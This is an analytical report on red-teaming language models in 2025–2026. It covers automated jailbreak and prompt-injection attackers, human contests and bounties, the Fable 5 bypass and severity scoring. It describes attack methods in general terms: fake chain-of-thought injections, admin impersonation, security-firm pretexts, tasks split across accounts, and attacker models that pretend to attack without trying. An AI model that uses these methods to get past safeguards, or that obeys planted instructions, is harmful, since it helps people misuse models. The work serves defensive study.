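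Anthropic had meanwhile decided that its bounty was no longer enough. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks internally, probably with a lot of automation, at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), it met that goal in October.

The company compared its new system with bounties that ran between April and September, using the same eight biological questions and three generations of classifiers, for 24 question-classifier pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

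This comparison is much closer to fair than any from 2025, because people and a program attacked the same classifiers with the same questions. But Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it was met. The 24 results also aren't independent, since an attack that works on one generation of classifiers may well work on the next.

*Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's announcement by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, describes the system, called Anvil, in more detail. Anvil runs many copies of Claude in parallel, and each revises its attack as the target replies. Researchers can give it strategies to start from.

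The automated attack was compared with a fairly weak human effort. In one of the biological bounties, participants worked for 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions. However many people signed up, together they worked only about 60 hours a week, the equivalent of one and a half full-time jobs. The private bounty that ended in early 2025 had received about ten times as many hours.

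Anvil may also have had better information than bounty hunters or criminals, who don't have tools for probing the classifier's scores. 智东西 reports that Anthropic's previous automated system lacked such tools, which suggests that Anvil has them.

To see whether people and Anvil found the same kinds of attack, Anthropic had Claude sort samples of their attacks into 54 types of strategy. Of these, 30 appeared in both samples, 18 only in people's attacks, and six only in Anvil's. A developer relying only on Anvil would have missed a third of the types, and one relying only on people would have missed a ninth.

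The types that only people found were mostly less effective, with a median score of 0.38 compared with 0.65 for Anvil's six. Anvil also had the higher average score on 21 of the 30 shared types. So Anvil was better at carrying out attacks, while people tried a wider range of them. Anvil looks like the better tester for a developer that wants to know how bad the worst jailbreak is today. The weaker human ideas could still be useful for training the next classifier, or could prove stronger once a program has worked on them.

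Anthropic ran a similar comparison on computer security, with 24 pairs of a task and a protected model. Anvil broke all 24, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours to find its first success in each. Outside experts tried 22 and reported success in 11. Anthropic rejected nine of those because it found that the experts had used a second model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run some of the attack code, and the rules required the protected model to do every step.

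That rule makes sense for measuring one model's safeguards. But a criminal would be willing to get the hard part from Claude and the rest from somewhere else, as the human experts did on nine occasions.

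## July 2026: OpenAI's trained attacker and the comparison with people

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model it trained specifically to attack other models. OpenAI reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios in a prompt injection test, compared with 13% for people. Anvil, the system Anthropic described in October, instead runs copies of an existing model.

This is good evidence that a program can now find prompt injections in most of the scenarios it attacks, but much weaker evidence that people are worse at finding them, because the two sides worked under different conditions and the 13% probably doesn't measure what it seems to. The result also provides little evidence about jailbreaks, which GPT-Red practised less.

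### One round of training

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models learn by competing.

The training program first chooses a task and a defender. Here the defender is the bakery's assistant, and the manager has asked it to summarise customer reviews. The program then chooses one place where an outsider could write, such as a review, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the assistant to order four hundred eggs. The attacker typically sees the manager's latest message and the original review.

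The attacker writes a new review, tries it on the defender, and revises it based on the result. It can repeat this process and write code to test many versions at once. These practice runs don't count. When the attacker stops testing or runs out of time, it submits a final version, and the program gives it no reward if that version breaks the rules.

If the attack is valid, the program inserts it and lets the assistant continue. The attacker gets a reward if the assistant orders the eggs, and the defender gets one if it finishes the summary without ordering them. If the defender didn't have to finish the summary, it could avoid every attack by refusing to read reviews. Reinforcement learning then updates both models before the next round.

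As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find others. In OpenAI's smaller experiments, the attacker's success rate dipped when the defender learned to block a strategy, then recovered as the attacker found a new one. Defenders trained this way were also more robust than defenders trained against an attacker that never changed.

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5. Training it took roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models, and OpenAI calls this the largest documented safety training run.

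### Many opponents and strict rules

The automated attackers of 2022 to 2024 tended to find one trick and repeat it. OpenAI had the same problem when it trained an attacker against a single defender. With several defenders, a trick that works on one may fail against another, so the attacker has to look for each one's weaknesses. In an early run with nine defenders, the researchers took attacks that had worked on one and replayed them against the other eight. Many didn't transfer well, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to specific defenders.

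The rules matter because the attacker learns whatever earns a reward. If it could rewrite the manager's instructions, it would ask for eggs there, and neither model would learn anything about reviews. OpenAI therefore lets the attacker change only one tool result or a few unimportant files. Ordinary code and AI models check that it stays within those limits.

Even a rule that code can check may have loopholes. In some of OpenAI's training tasks, which it calls direct prompt injection, the attacker writes the user's message and tries to make the model break an instruction from the company running it. One instruction banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. An attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the checking code would count as a violation. OpenAI says its attackers commonly exploit ambiguities like this. Code can confirm that the model broke a rule, but someone still has to choose rules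 whose violation would matter.

### The contest behind the 13%

The human figure comes from a public contest held in late 2025 by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, with support from AISI and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made 271,588 unique attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded.

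In each scenario, the contestant controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement on a web page. Contestants could read the whole conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action they had to cause. According to Gray Swan, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the action and hid it from the user.

According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, contests like this better show how well defences will hold up against real adversaries, who keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to each target. In one respect, the contest was easier than most real attacks, because contestants could first read the user's conversation with the assistant, which a stranger sending an email can rarely do.

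The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity. One person found a template that presented the agent's situation as a simulation with its own controls. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine of the models.

The contest also shows that a model's attack success rate can differ widely depending on whether it is measured per attempt or per scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to attack, and only 0.5% of attempts on it succeeded. But contestants found at least one successful attack on it in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%.

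### What the 13% probably measures

OpenAI built an internal replica of the contest and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in it. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training, so it couldn't simply repeat attacks it had already learned.

OpenAI's announcement presents both figures as shares of scenarios. If the 13% means that people succeeded at least once in only 13% of scenarios, it conflicts with the contest's data. Dziemian and colleagues compiled a benchmark that includes 109 successful attacks on GPT-5.1, with no more than nine from any one scenario. Those attacks must have come from at least 13 of the 41 scenarios (109/9 is just over 12), or about 32%. The true share was probably higher, because GPT-5.1 joined the contest only for its second main wave and faced fewer scenarios and fewer attempts than most other models.

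The 13% is more likely to be the average success rate of individual human attacks. OpenAI refers to average attack success rates in its full paper, and reports that GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. GPT-5.5 did much better once it could practise on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. If so, OpenAI is comparing an attacker that practised for each scenario, at 84%, with a typical attack from a crowd of people, at 13%.

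That difference could account for much of the gap. If each human attack had an independent 13% chance of working, 13 attacks on a scenario would produce at least one success about 84% of the time (1 − 0.87^13). The same attackers could therefore score 13% or 84%, depending on whether the score counts successful attacks or scenarios with at least one success. Real attacks aren't independent, so the 84% isn't an estimate of what people would have achieved.

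Differences between the contest and the replica may also have lowered the human figure. The contest ran GPT-5.1 without step-by-step reasoning, and OpenAI doesn't say which setting it used in the replica. If reasoning was on, attacks that people wrote for the non-reasoning version might have failed.

The two sides also had different help.

| | Contestants | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 13 models, with their names hidden | GPT-5.1 |
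| Attempts | Spread over models and scenarios as people chose | Repeated practice on the target |
| Feedback | The agent's response, then a verdict on request | A practice tool that can return the agent's actions, word probabilities and graders' comments |
| Preparation | Whatever experience they had | A very large training run against earlier OpenAI models |
| Hiding the attack from the user | Required | Not stated |

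The last row could matter a great deal, because GPT-Red had a considerably easier task if the replica left out the check on what the user would see. Among the more robust models in the contest, including GPT-5, only 24% to 46% of the attacks that caused the harmful action also passed that check. The 2025 contest had a similar imbalance. Nasr and colleagues required their contestants to ensure that the user's own task was still completed, while the automated attacks only had to reach the attacker's goal.

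OpenAI adds in a footnote that the result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than people, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. A fairer comparison would give skilled people the same target, the same practice tool and a fixed budget, and count the scenarios each side broke.

The 84% is better supported than the gap. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, built an automated attacker at Pennsylvania State University and tested it on 21 of the contest's scenarios. It broke GPT-5.1 in 13 of them (61.9%), using only about ten queries for each. With so few scenarios, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. But the result comes from outside OpenAI and makes it plausible that a strong program can beat GPT-5.1 most of the time.

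Wang and colleagues' attacker, PIMiner, also needed no training run like GPT-Red's. It keeps written notes on which strategies worked, where, and when they failed, and looks up the relevant notes before each new attack. The code is published, so this degree of automation is available to far more people than just OpenAI's researchers.

### A vending machine and a rediscovered trick

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working system in its own office, a vending machine installed by Andon Labs. An AI agent runs the machine, talking to customers, setting prices and ordering stock. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, getting the agent to order something worth over $100 and sell it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. In the attack that OpenAI describes, GPT-Red made its message look as if it came from a trusted administrator.

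This test is closer to a real attack than a benchmark is, because GPT-Red didn't know everything about the underlying model and software. But OpenAI gave it a description of the system and a close simulation to practise on. A thief would have to build that simulation, or practise on the machine itself and risk someone noticing. The test also covered only one machine, and OpenAI doesn't report how people did against it.

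The second test used a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini and ten tasks in which the attacker had to extract private data. GPT-Red and an ordinary copy of GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red solved harder ones. This suggests GPT-Red's training added something beyond the model's general ability, though again no people took part.

OpenAI says an early version of GPT-Red found a new class of attack, which the company calls fake chain-of-thought. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. The planted text imitates that reasoning, and the model treats it as a conclusion it has already reached. In the bakery example, the review would contain what looked like the assistant's own notes on why it must order eggs. OpenAI says such attacks worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time.

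People used the same idea, fake chain-of-thought, in the contest in late 2025, either before OpenAI's program or at about the same time. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the contest's attacks into more than two dozen strategies, and fake chain-of-thought had the highest success rate, at 4.3% of attempts, just ahead of the next strategy at 4.1%. OpenAI says that its model found the attack independently, that it was novel at the time, and that other researchers found it too.

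The program rediscovered one of the best available strategies on its own, apparently by trial and error. That is still impressive, but it doesn't show that a program will find attacks that people would miss.

### Resisting the attacker used in training

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI found no loss of normal abilities and no increase in needless refusals.

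GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained against GPT-Red. GPT-Red could still adjust its attacks during a test, but it had no chance to develop new strategies by training against GPT-5.6. A low failure rate shows that GPT-5.6 learned to stop GPT-Red's attacks, but an attacker with different methods might do much better.

GPT-5.6 did much worse in some of OpenAI's own tests than the 0.05% figure alone would suggest. OpenAI reserved GPT-Red's strongest attacks, whole sets of tasks and the entire area of coding agents for one group of tests. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. Grading errors may account for some of the failures, and OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases.

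After a person corrected one grading mistake, the results showed that GPT-5.6 had resisted every human attack in OpenAI's copy of the contest data. But by then those attacks were a static test set written for older models.

Google DeepMind researchers measured how much the choice of attacker matters. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent Gemini models fail on fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from Gray Swan's contests. The researchers then had 16 AI agents attack together, in eight teams that shared notes and could see the best attempts so far. They ran the same set-up with each of four models as the attacker. The figures below are the shares of 100 scenarios in which the target withstood the first 150 tries.

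| Attacking model | Gemini 3.8 Flash as target | Gemini 4 Argon as target |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 76% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 77% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 34% | 87% |

A developer with only the first three attackers would have concluded that Gemini 4 Argon was immune. The fourth broke it in 13 scenarios, and in 34 when the limit rose to 320 tries. The three weaker attackers also got nearly identical results on Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the developer could not have predicted from their scores how much better the fourth would be.

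Learning during the test also helped the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood it in 35% of scenarios when Argon started with no saved strategies and kept none, but in 5% when Argon could save what worked in one scenario and use it in the next.

The goals in this study were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a conversation about tutoring. Models may resist more strongly when the action is plainly dangerous. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the separate protections that Google puts around its models. They attacked Gemini and several open models, not GPT-5.6 Sol, so their results give reason to doubt that 0.05% would hold against another attacker, but they don't show what the real figure would be.

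### From hijacked agents to dangerous answers

GPT-Red's best results concern prompt injection, where success is easy to recognise. A few lines of code can check whether the assistant followed an injected instruction, such as one to order eggs, so a training run can reward millions of attempts without a person reading any of them.

Evaluating a jailbreak requires judging whether the answer would help someone do harm. OpenAI has a model compare the answer with a description of the most harmful answer possible and score how close it comes. OpenAI also rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden information and only ask for a translation, and attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation with a user.

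These precautions are sensible, but they don't establish whether an answer is correct. In one of OpenAI's examples, the attacker turns a question about a chemical weapon into a question about an invented, harmless substance in a novel. The grader has to judge how much of the chemistry in the answer would apply to the weapon. GPT-Red could learn to exploit a score that is only roughly right, as OpenAI's 2024 attacker did.

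The skills may not carry over to jailbreaking either. Wang and colleagues note that a prompt injection has to fit both the user's innocent task and the attacker's goal, whereas a jailbreak depends mainly on the harmful request. A program that is good at disguising an order for eggs as part of summarising reviews hasn't necessarily learned how to get a dangerous question answered. Direct prompt injections are closer to jailbreaks because the user is the attacker, but in OpenAI's tests the forbidden act is typically something like revealing a PIN.

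OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, image-based attacks and multi-turn attacks. The limited multi-turn training could be a serious gap, because nearly all the human successes in Scale AI's 2024 comparison took more than one turn. OpenAI's paper gives no separate success rate for GPT-Red's jailbreaks.

Neither side of the 84% to 13% comparison faced classifier safeguards. Gray Swan asked companies to switch off their filters for the contest, and OpenAI's replica left out the protections its models normally have. Anthropic's October comparison between Anvil and bounty participants is therefore more relevant to misuse classifiers, even though GPT-Red had far more training than Anvil.

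### Attackers that refuse to attack

Safety training also makes it harder to build an automated attacker, because it teaches models not to help with jailbreaks. *ATTCK-R* (2026) reports that most of the instruction-trained models tested as attackers refused the role, and some kept up long exchanges with the target without ever making a real attempt.

That second kind of failure is easy to mistake for a strong defence, because the log shows failed attacks when nobody attacked. The problem is probably worst for the most dangerous subjects. One of the refused requests concerned a defamatory article, and a model that won't help with that is unlikely to help an attacker get instructions for a biological weapon.

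Developers can avoid the problem because they have versions of their models without this training. OpenAI used one as the attacker in its smaller self-play experiments, and it withholds GPT-Red from the public so that criminals can't use it. Government testers also sometimes get access to unrestricted models. Independent researchers usually have to find a commercial model that will cooperate or use a weaker open one, and Kurakin and colleagues' results suggest that a weaker attacker can miss a great deal.

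Refusals are less of an obstacle for prompt injection. Wang and colleagues ran their attacker on Claude through Anthropic's ordinary coding product, and it wrote working attacks. A request for a hidden instruction to move a calendar entry is plausibly less likely to trigger a refusal than a question about nerve agents, so outside researchers can check claims about prompt injection more easily than claims about the worst kinds of misuse.

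Companies still use human red-teamers. OpenAI says it will keep using human and third-party red-teaming alongside GPT-Red, layered safeguards and real-time monitoring. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan's contest has become a regular event, with further rounds in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The report also describes a three-week public bounty, paid for by several AI developers, in which people attack agents inside the software that customers use.

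## Since 2025: what developers learn from attackers in live use

Contestants, bounty hunters and programs such as GPT-Red all attack with a developer's permission. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish case studies of people who had no permission. Red-teaming exercises reward getting past a strong safeguard, but the criminals and propagandists in these case studies often asked for help that looked ordinary, spread their work over several accounts, or took part of it to another company's model.

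These case studies can't show how often real adversaries rely on a sophisticated jailbreak, because the companies choose which cases to publish and can choose only from the people they caught. A broader count covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 67.3% of them, or about 560, used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. But Anthropic was matching the accounts to known methods of cyberattack, so the count doesn't measure how they got past Claude's safeguards.

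### Pretexts, split tasks and spare accounts

The best-known false pretext comes from an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reports that the attackers told Claude it worked for a legitimate security company and was helping with defensive tests. They also split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless on its own. They targeted about thirty organisations and breached a few.

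Anthropic calls this a jailbreak. It used role-play and split tasks, which participants in Anthropic's first private bounty had already tried without finding a universal jailbreak. The classifiers in that bounty covered a narrow set of questions about weapons. Computer security is harder to guard because honest testers and attackers make many of the same requests.

Other attackers spread their work across several accounts. In a 2025 campaign known as ScopeCreep, Russian-speaking attackers opened a new ChatGPT account with a temporary email address for each session and made one small improvement to their malware each time, according to Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors*. OpenAI (2025) later described a Russian-language operator who used several accounts to develop malware and password-stealing tools. Investigators linked those accounts to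 criminal groups after seeing evidence of the accounts' activity posted in the groups' Telegram channel, a connection the chats alone might never have revealed.

Some requests contain almost nothing for a safeguard to detect. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose members asked ChatGPT to write and polish their work reports. Editing a work report is not grounds for blocking a request, but these reports revealed how the operation tried to avoid discovery. Hired testers can guess at such requests, but they don't work for a propaganda office that requires progress reports.

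Real adversaries also combine models, which OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes as a growing pattern. In one case, OpenAI found that a probably Russian influence operation it had caught before was back and using ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. In its October comparison, Anthropic had rejected nine successes by human experts because they combined models in this way.

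The two companies describe the effects differently. OpenAI wrote in October 2025, after disrupting more than 40 networks in about twenty months, that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster and weren't gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Anthropic (2025) had warned two months earlier that criminals with few technical skills were carrying out complex operations that used to require years of training. Both could be right, because AI can let more people carry out existing kinds of attack. A defender who only looks for new kinds would miss this growth in the number of capable attackers.

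Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks. Developers therefore shouldn't neglect the hard cases, even though others look ordinary. Together, these cases suggest that a developer needs at least two kinds of protection, because a better filter for dangerous answers won't stop a request that is dangerous only when combined with forty others.

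### From a flag to a ban

Account-level monitoring looks for those combinations. Suppose a customer at the bakery asks on Monday how long to cream butter, on Tuesday which tin suits a lemon cake, and on Wednesday how hot the oven should be, using a different name each day. No single conversation contains the secret recipe, so the bakery has to link the three names, perhaps because they share a payment card or paste in the same half-finished recipe.

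Besides its classifiers, Anthropic (2025) describes tools that look for patterns across many conversations. These tools can work slowly because they don't have to decide in a fraction of a second whether to interrupt a reply.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a process in which leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators then review the activity, try to identify who is behind it, ban the accounts, and use what they learned to improve the defences. In the espionage case, Anthropic spent about ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

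People have to investigate partly because hostile users are rare. If a service had ten million users, 100 of them hostile, a monitor that flagged 90% of the hostile users and 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90 hostile users and about 10,000 innocent ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. These numbers are invented, but any service with many users has a version of this problem.

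Bans also have limited effect on people who can open new accounts, as the returning Russian operation shows. But when attackers return, investigators can compare their old and new methods, and any change may show which part of the defence was hindering the attackers.

### Turning one attack into thousands

Once a developer has seen a new jailbreak, automation can speed up the repair. Anthropic did this in 2025 by training a classifier on machine-written variations of a known jailbreak. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had proposed the method in *Rapid Response* as an alternative to building a defence that never fails. If the bakery catches a customer asking for the lemon cake recipe as part of a story about a baker, it can generate thousands of similar requests, with stories about pastry chefs and grandmothers, and train its filter on those.

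The researchers compared five ways of using the generated attacks. The best was to train a classifier to screen users' inputs. With one example of each jailbreaking strategy, this cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on attacks like the examples, and by a factor of more than 15 on less similar ones. The defense's effectiveness depended on the quality of the model writing the variations and on how many it wrote.

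In *Rapid Response*, the researchers supplied the first example of a jailbreak themselves, and most of the response after that was automated. A company running a live service must find that example, whether through monitoring, a bounty, a public forum, or an automated attacker that discovers the jailbreak first. Which source matters most depends on how well each covers the attacks people will actually use, which the 240-fold figure doesn't measure.

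### Bounties that stay open

Anthropic's early bounties ran for fixed periods, but its current one is continuous. Anthropic says the program's purposes include finding universal jailbreaks and testing whether the company's monitoring detects attacks. It also wants to give people a single legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public.

After the Fable 5 dispute in June 2026, Anthropic added a channel for reporting jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account of the terms, which also covers OpenAI's biological bounty, shows that Anthropic treats cyberattacks and biology differently.

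| | Anthropic, biology | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top reward | $35,000 | $50,000 | None |
| Who can take part | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Yes, even for repaired jailbreaks | Yes, for all prompts and findings | No |
| Telling other affected companies | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |
| Publishing | Only with Anthropic's consent | Covered by the agreement | Allowed once the timing is agreed |

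Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the cyber channel is more open because Anthropic created it under political pressure, not because the risk is different. They want year-round bounties with published grading standards, and an independent body to receive reports and pass them to every affected company. Their proposal copies a system that computer security has used since 1988.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper both have a personal interest in the subject. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the company behind the Grok models, with evidence of a universal jailbreak, including a redacted example of step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google, Meta and xAI all exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs. Google says such problems take long-term work by several disciplines to fix. Barton-Cooper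 and Gleave disagree. They argue that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples, as *Rapid Response* had reported.

The secrecy is partly justified, because a working jailbreak for biological weapons is dangerous to publish, at least until the company has fixed the weakness. But companies keep even fixed jailbreaks secret, so most of what outsiders know about the standing bounties is what the companies choose to release. The fullest results so far are those Anthropic published in October to show that its automated attacker had outperformed bounty participants. A company that grades its own bounty also has a reason to grade strictly, because each universal jailbreak it accepts weakens its claim to a strong defence.

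Jailbreak bounties also compete with bounties for other kinds of flaw for skilled people. Ticong (2026) reported in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* that in November 2026 OpenAI raised its bug bounty rewards to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws and planned an AI-powered security sprint with outside researchers. Someone deciding whether to spend several months on a jailbreak or on another kind of flaw can compare the rewards.

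### The bypass that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws and was available only to selected partners. Fable 5 was the version for everyone else, and it had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had put on a model.

Three days later, the model was no longer available. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had told US officials that its researchers could jailbreak the model and reach capabilities that threatened national security. At least five other companies also called officials. The government placed export controls on both models, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut off access for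 everyone.

There was certainly a bypass, but people disagree about how serious it was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tried could write the demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions any defender would ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been overconfident and that, instead of dismissing the weakness, it should have fixed it or paused access.

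Anthropic's tests are good evidence about the examples in the report, though Anthropic ran them itself and had a large stake in the result. They are weaker evidence about what else the same technique could have unlocked. Anthropic says Fable 5 was designed to block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error, and that the bypass unlocked requests within this margin but not the dangerous ones.

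Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. The classifier also flags more innocent requests during ordinary programming. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't indicate how well the system would block a different one.

Amazon's researchers weren't real adversaries, and neither Anthropic nor Axios says how much of their search was automated. The episode therefore doesn't help decide whether people or programs are better at finding jailbreaks. The hard part was judging what the discovery meant, and more automated attacks would have produced more discoveries without making them easier to judge.

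Anthropic changed its testing in response and now relies on several groups of people. Government testers are to get earlier access to models and safeguards, and help from Anthropic staff. Outside researchers can report cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, and a new team watches the main reporting channels around the clock. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would also work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score jailbreaks.

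### How bad is a jailbreak?

A draft of that scoring system came out in July. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published a similar one. The Forum's version covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Kumari reports in *Explained* that it is open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

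Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3.

| | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools | Close to a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort |
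| Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of money, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The framework combines them into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits the other scores, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere is of little concern, however easy it is to use. By this standard, the Fable 5 bypass would score very low if Anthropic's tests are right.

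The same jailbreak can score differently over time. In its draft, Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Severity scores in both systems are based partly on how easily an attacker could get the jailbreak, not on whether a person or a program found it. In Anthropic's draft, a technique gets the full score for discoverability if it is public or very easy to find, and zero if it took months of specialist work or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret. The same prompt for the same model is therefore rated less severe if it comes from a bounty hunter's report than if it appears on a criminal forum.

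Scoring jailbreaks on ease of discovery is a sensible way to decide what to repair first, but automation complicates it. UK AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers used accounts exempt from bans. That counts as privileged access, so the attack would probably score low for ease of discovery, yet the search cost only about $330. If automated attackers keep getting cheaper and better, a jailbreak that needs special equipment this year may need only a laptop next year, and a company would have to revise its old scores as well as score new reports.

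Use by a real adversary affects how Anthropic responds to a jailbreak. The company promises to begin emergency measures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, but it has to know that the attack is happening. The draft also allows reviewers to raise a score when they think the rubric underestimates the real risk, but never to lower it.

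### The attackers nobody sees

Threat reports describe only the attackers who were caught. If Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse in a year, the total number of accounts misused that way might have been 1,000 or 100,000, and we can't tell which from the bans alone. The attackers who weren't caught probably also behave differently, since those who use careful pretexts, ask for little and never return are harder to catch than those who send hundreds of suspicious requests. A defence trained on the attackers it caught may therefore get better mainly at catching careless ones.

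Buying a finished jailbreak would attract especially little notice, because the buyer skips the development stage, which can set off thousands of flags, as UK AISI's search did. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note Anthropic's warning that researchers might sell jailbreaks on a black market if they lack well-paid legitimate channels.

A lack of reported cases is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, surveillance and biological misuse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the only case involving Fable or Mythos-class models was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. Strong safeguards may have deterred or stopped attackers. But Fable 5 was publicly available for little more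 than two months of that period, and the report could not include successful misuse that nobody noticed.

Attackers can also move to a model that is easier to break. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four leading models with combinations of more than 60 publicly known jailbreaking techniques (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). A program assembled 1,000 of these combinations at random, and experts guided the construction of another 500. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one subject area.

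| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 |
| Cost of finding one | About $58 | About $278 | Over $14,200, with none found |

If each attack counts at most once, about 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. For Gemini, the shares were about 2% and 46%. Human guidance made the search far more productive, but random search alone still found universal jailbreaks for both models.

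FAR.AI used a deliberately basic set of attacks, so a model that withstood them all may still be vulnerable to stronger ones. Five days after the results came out, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had withstood every attack.

If an attacker gives up on Claude and succeeds with Grok, Anthropic may see only a few blocked requests, which look like a successful defense. xAI might see the rest if it is looking, but neither company would see the whole attempt unless they shared what they knew.

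Developers can't see what attackers do with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Guardrails Under Test*, which reports a pilot by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, concludes that users can probably remove the safeguards from all such models. When someone runs one on their own computer, the developer has no account to flag or ban, and can't take the copy back even if it learns how that person used it.

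## The argument that misuse defences need live attackers

OpenAI and Anthropic have learned from the criminals and propagandists they caught. A stronger claim is that developers will still need real adversaries, however good automated red-teaming becomes. The argument for this claim has four premises.

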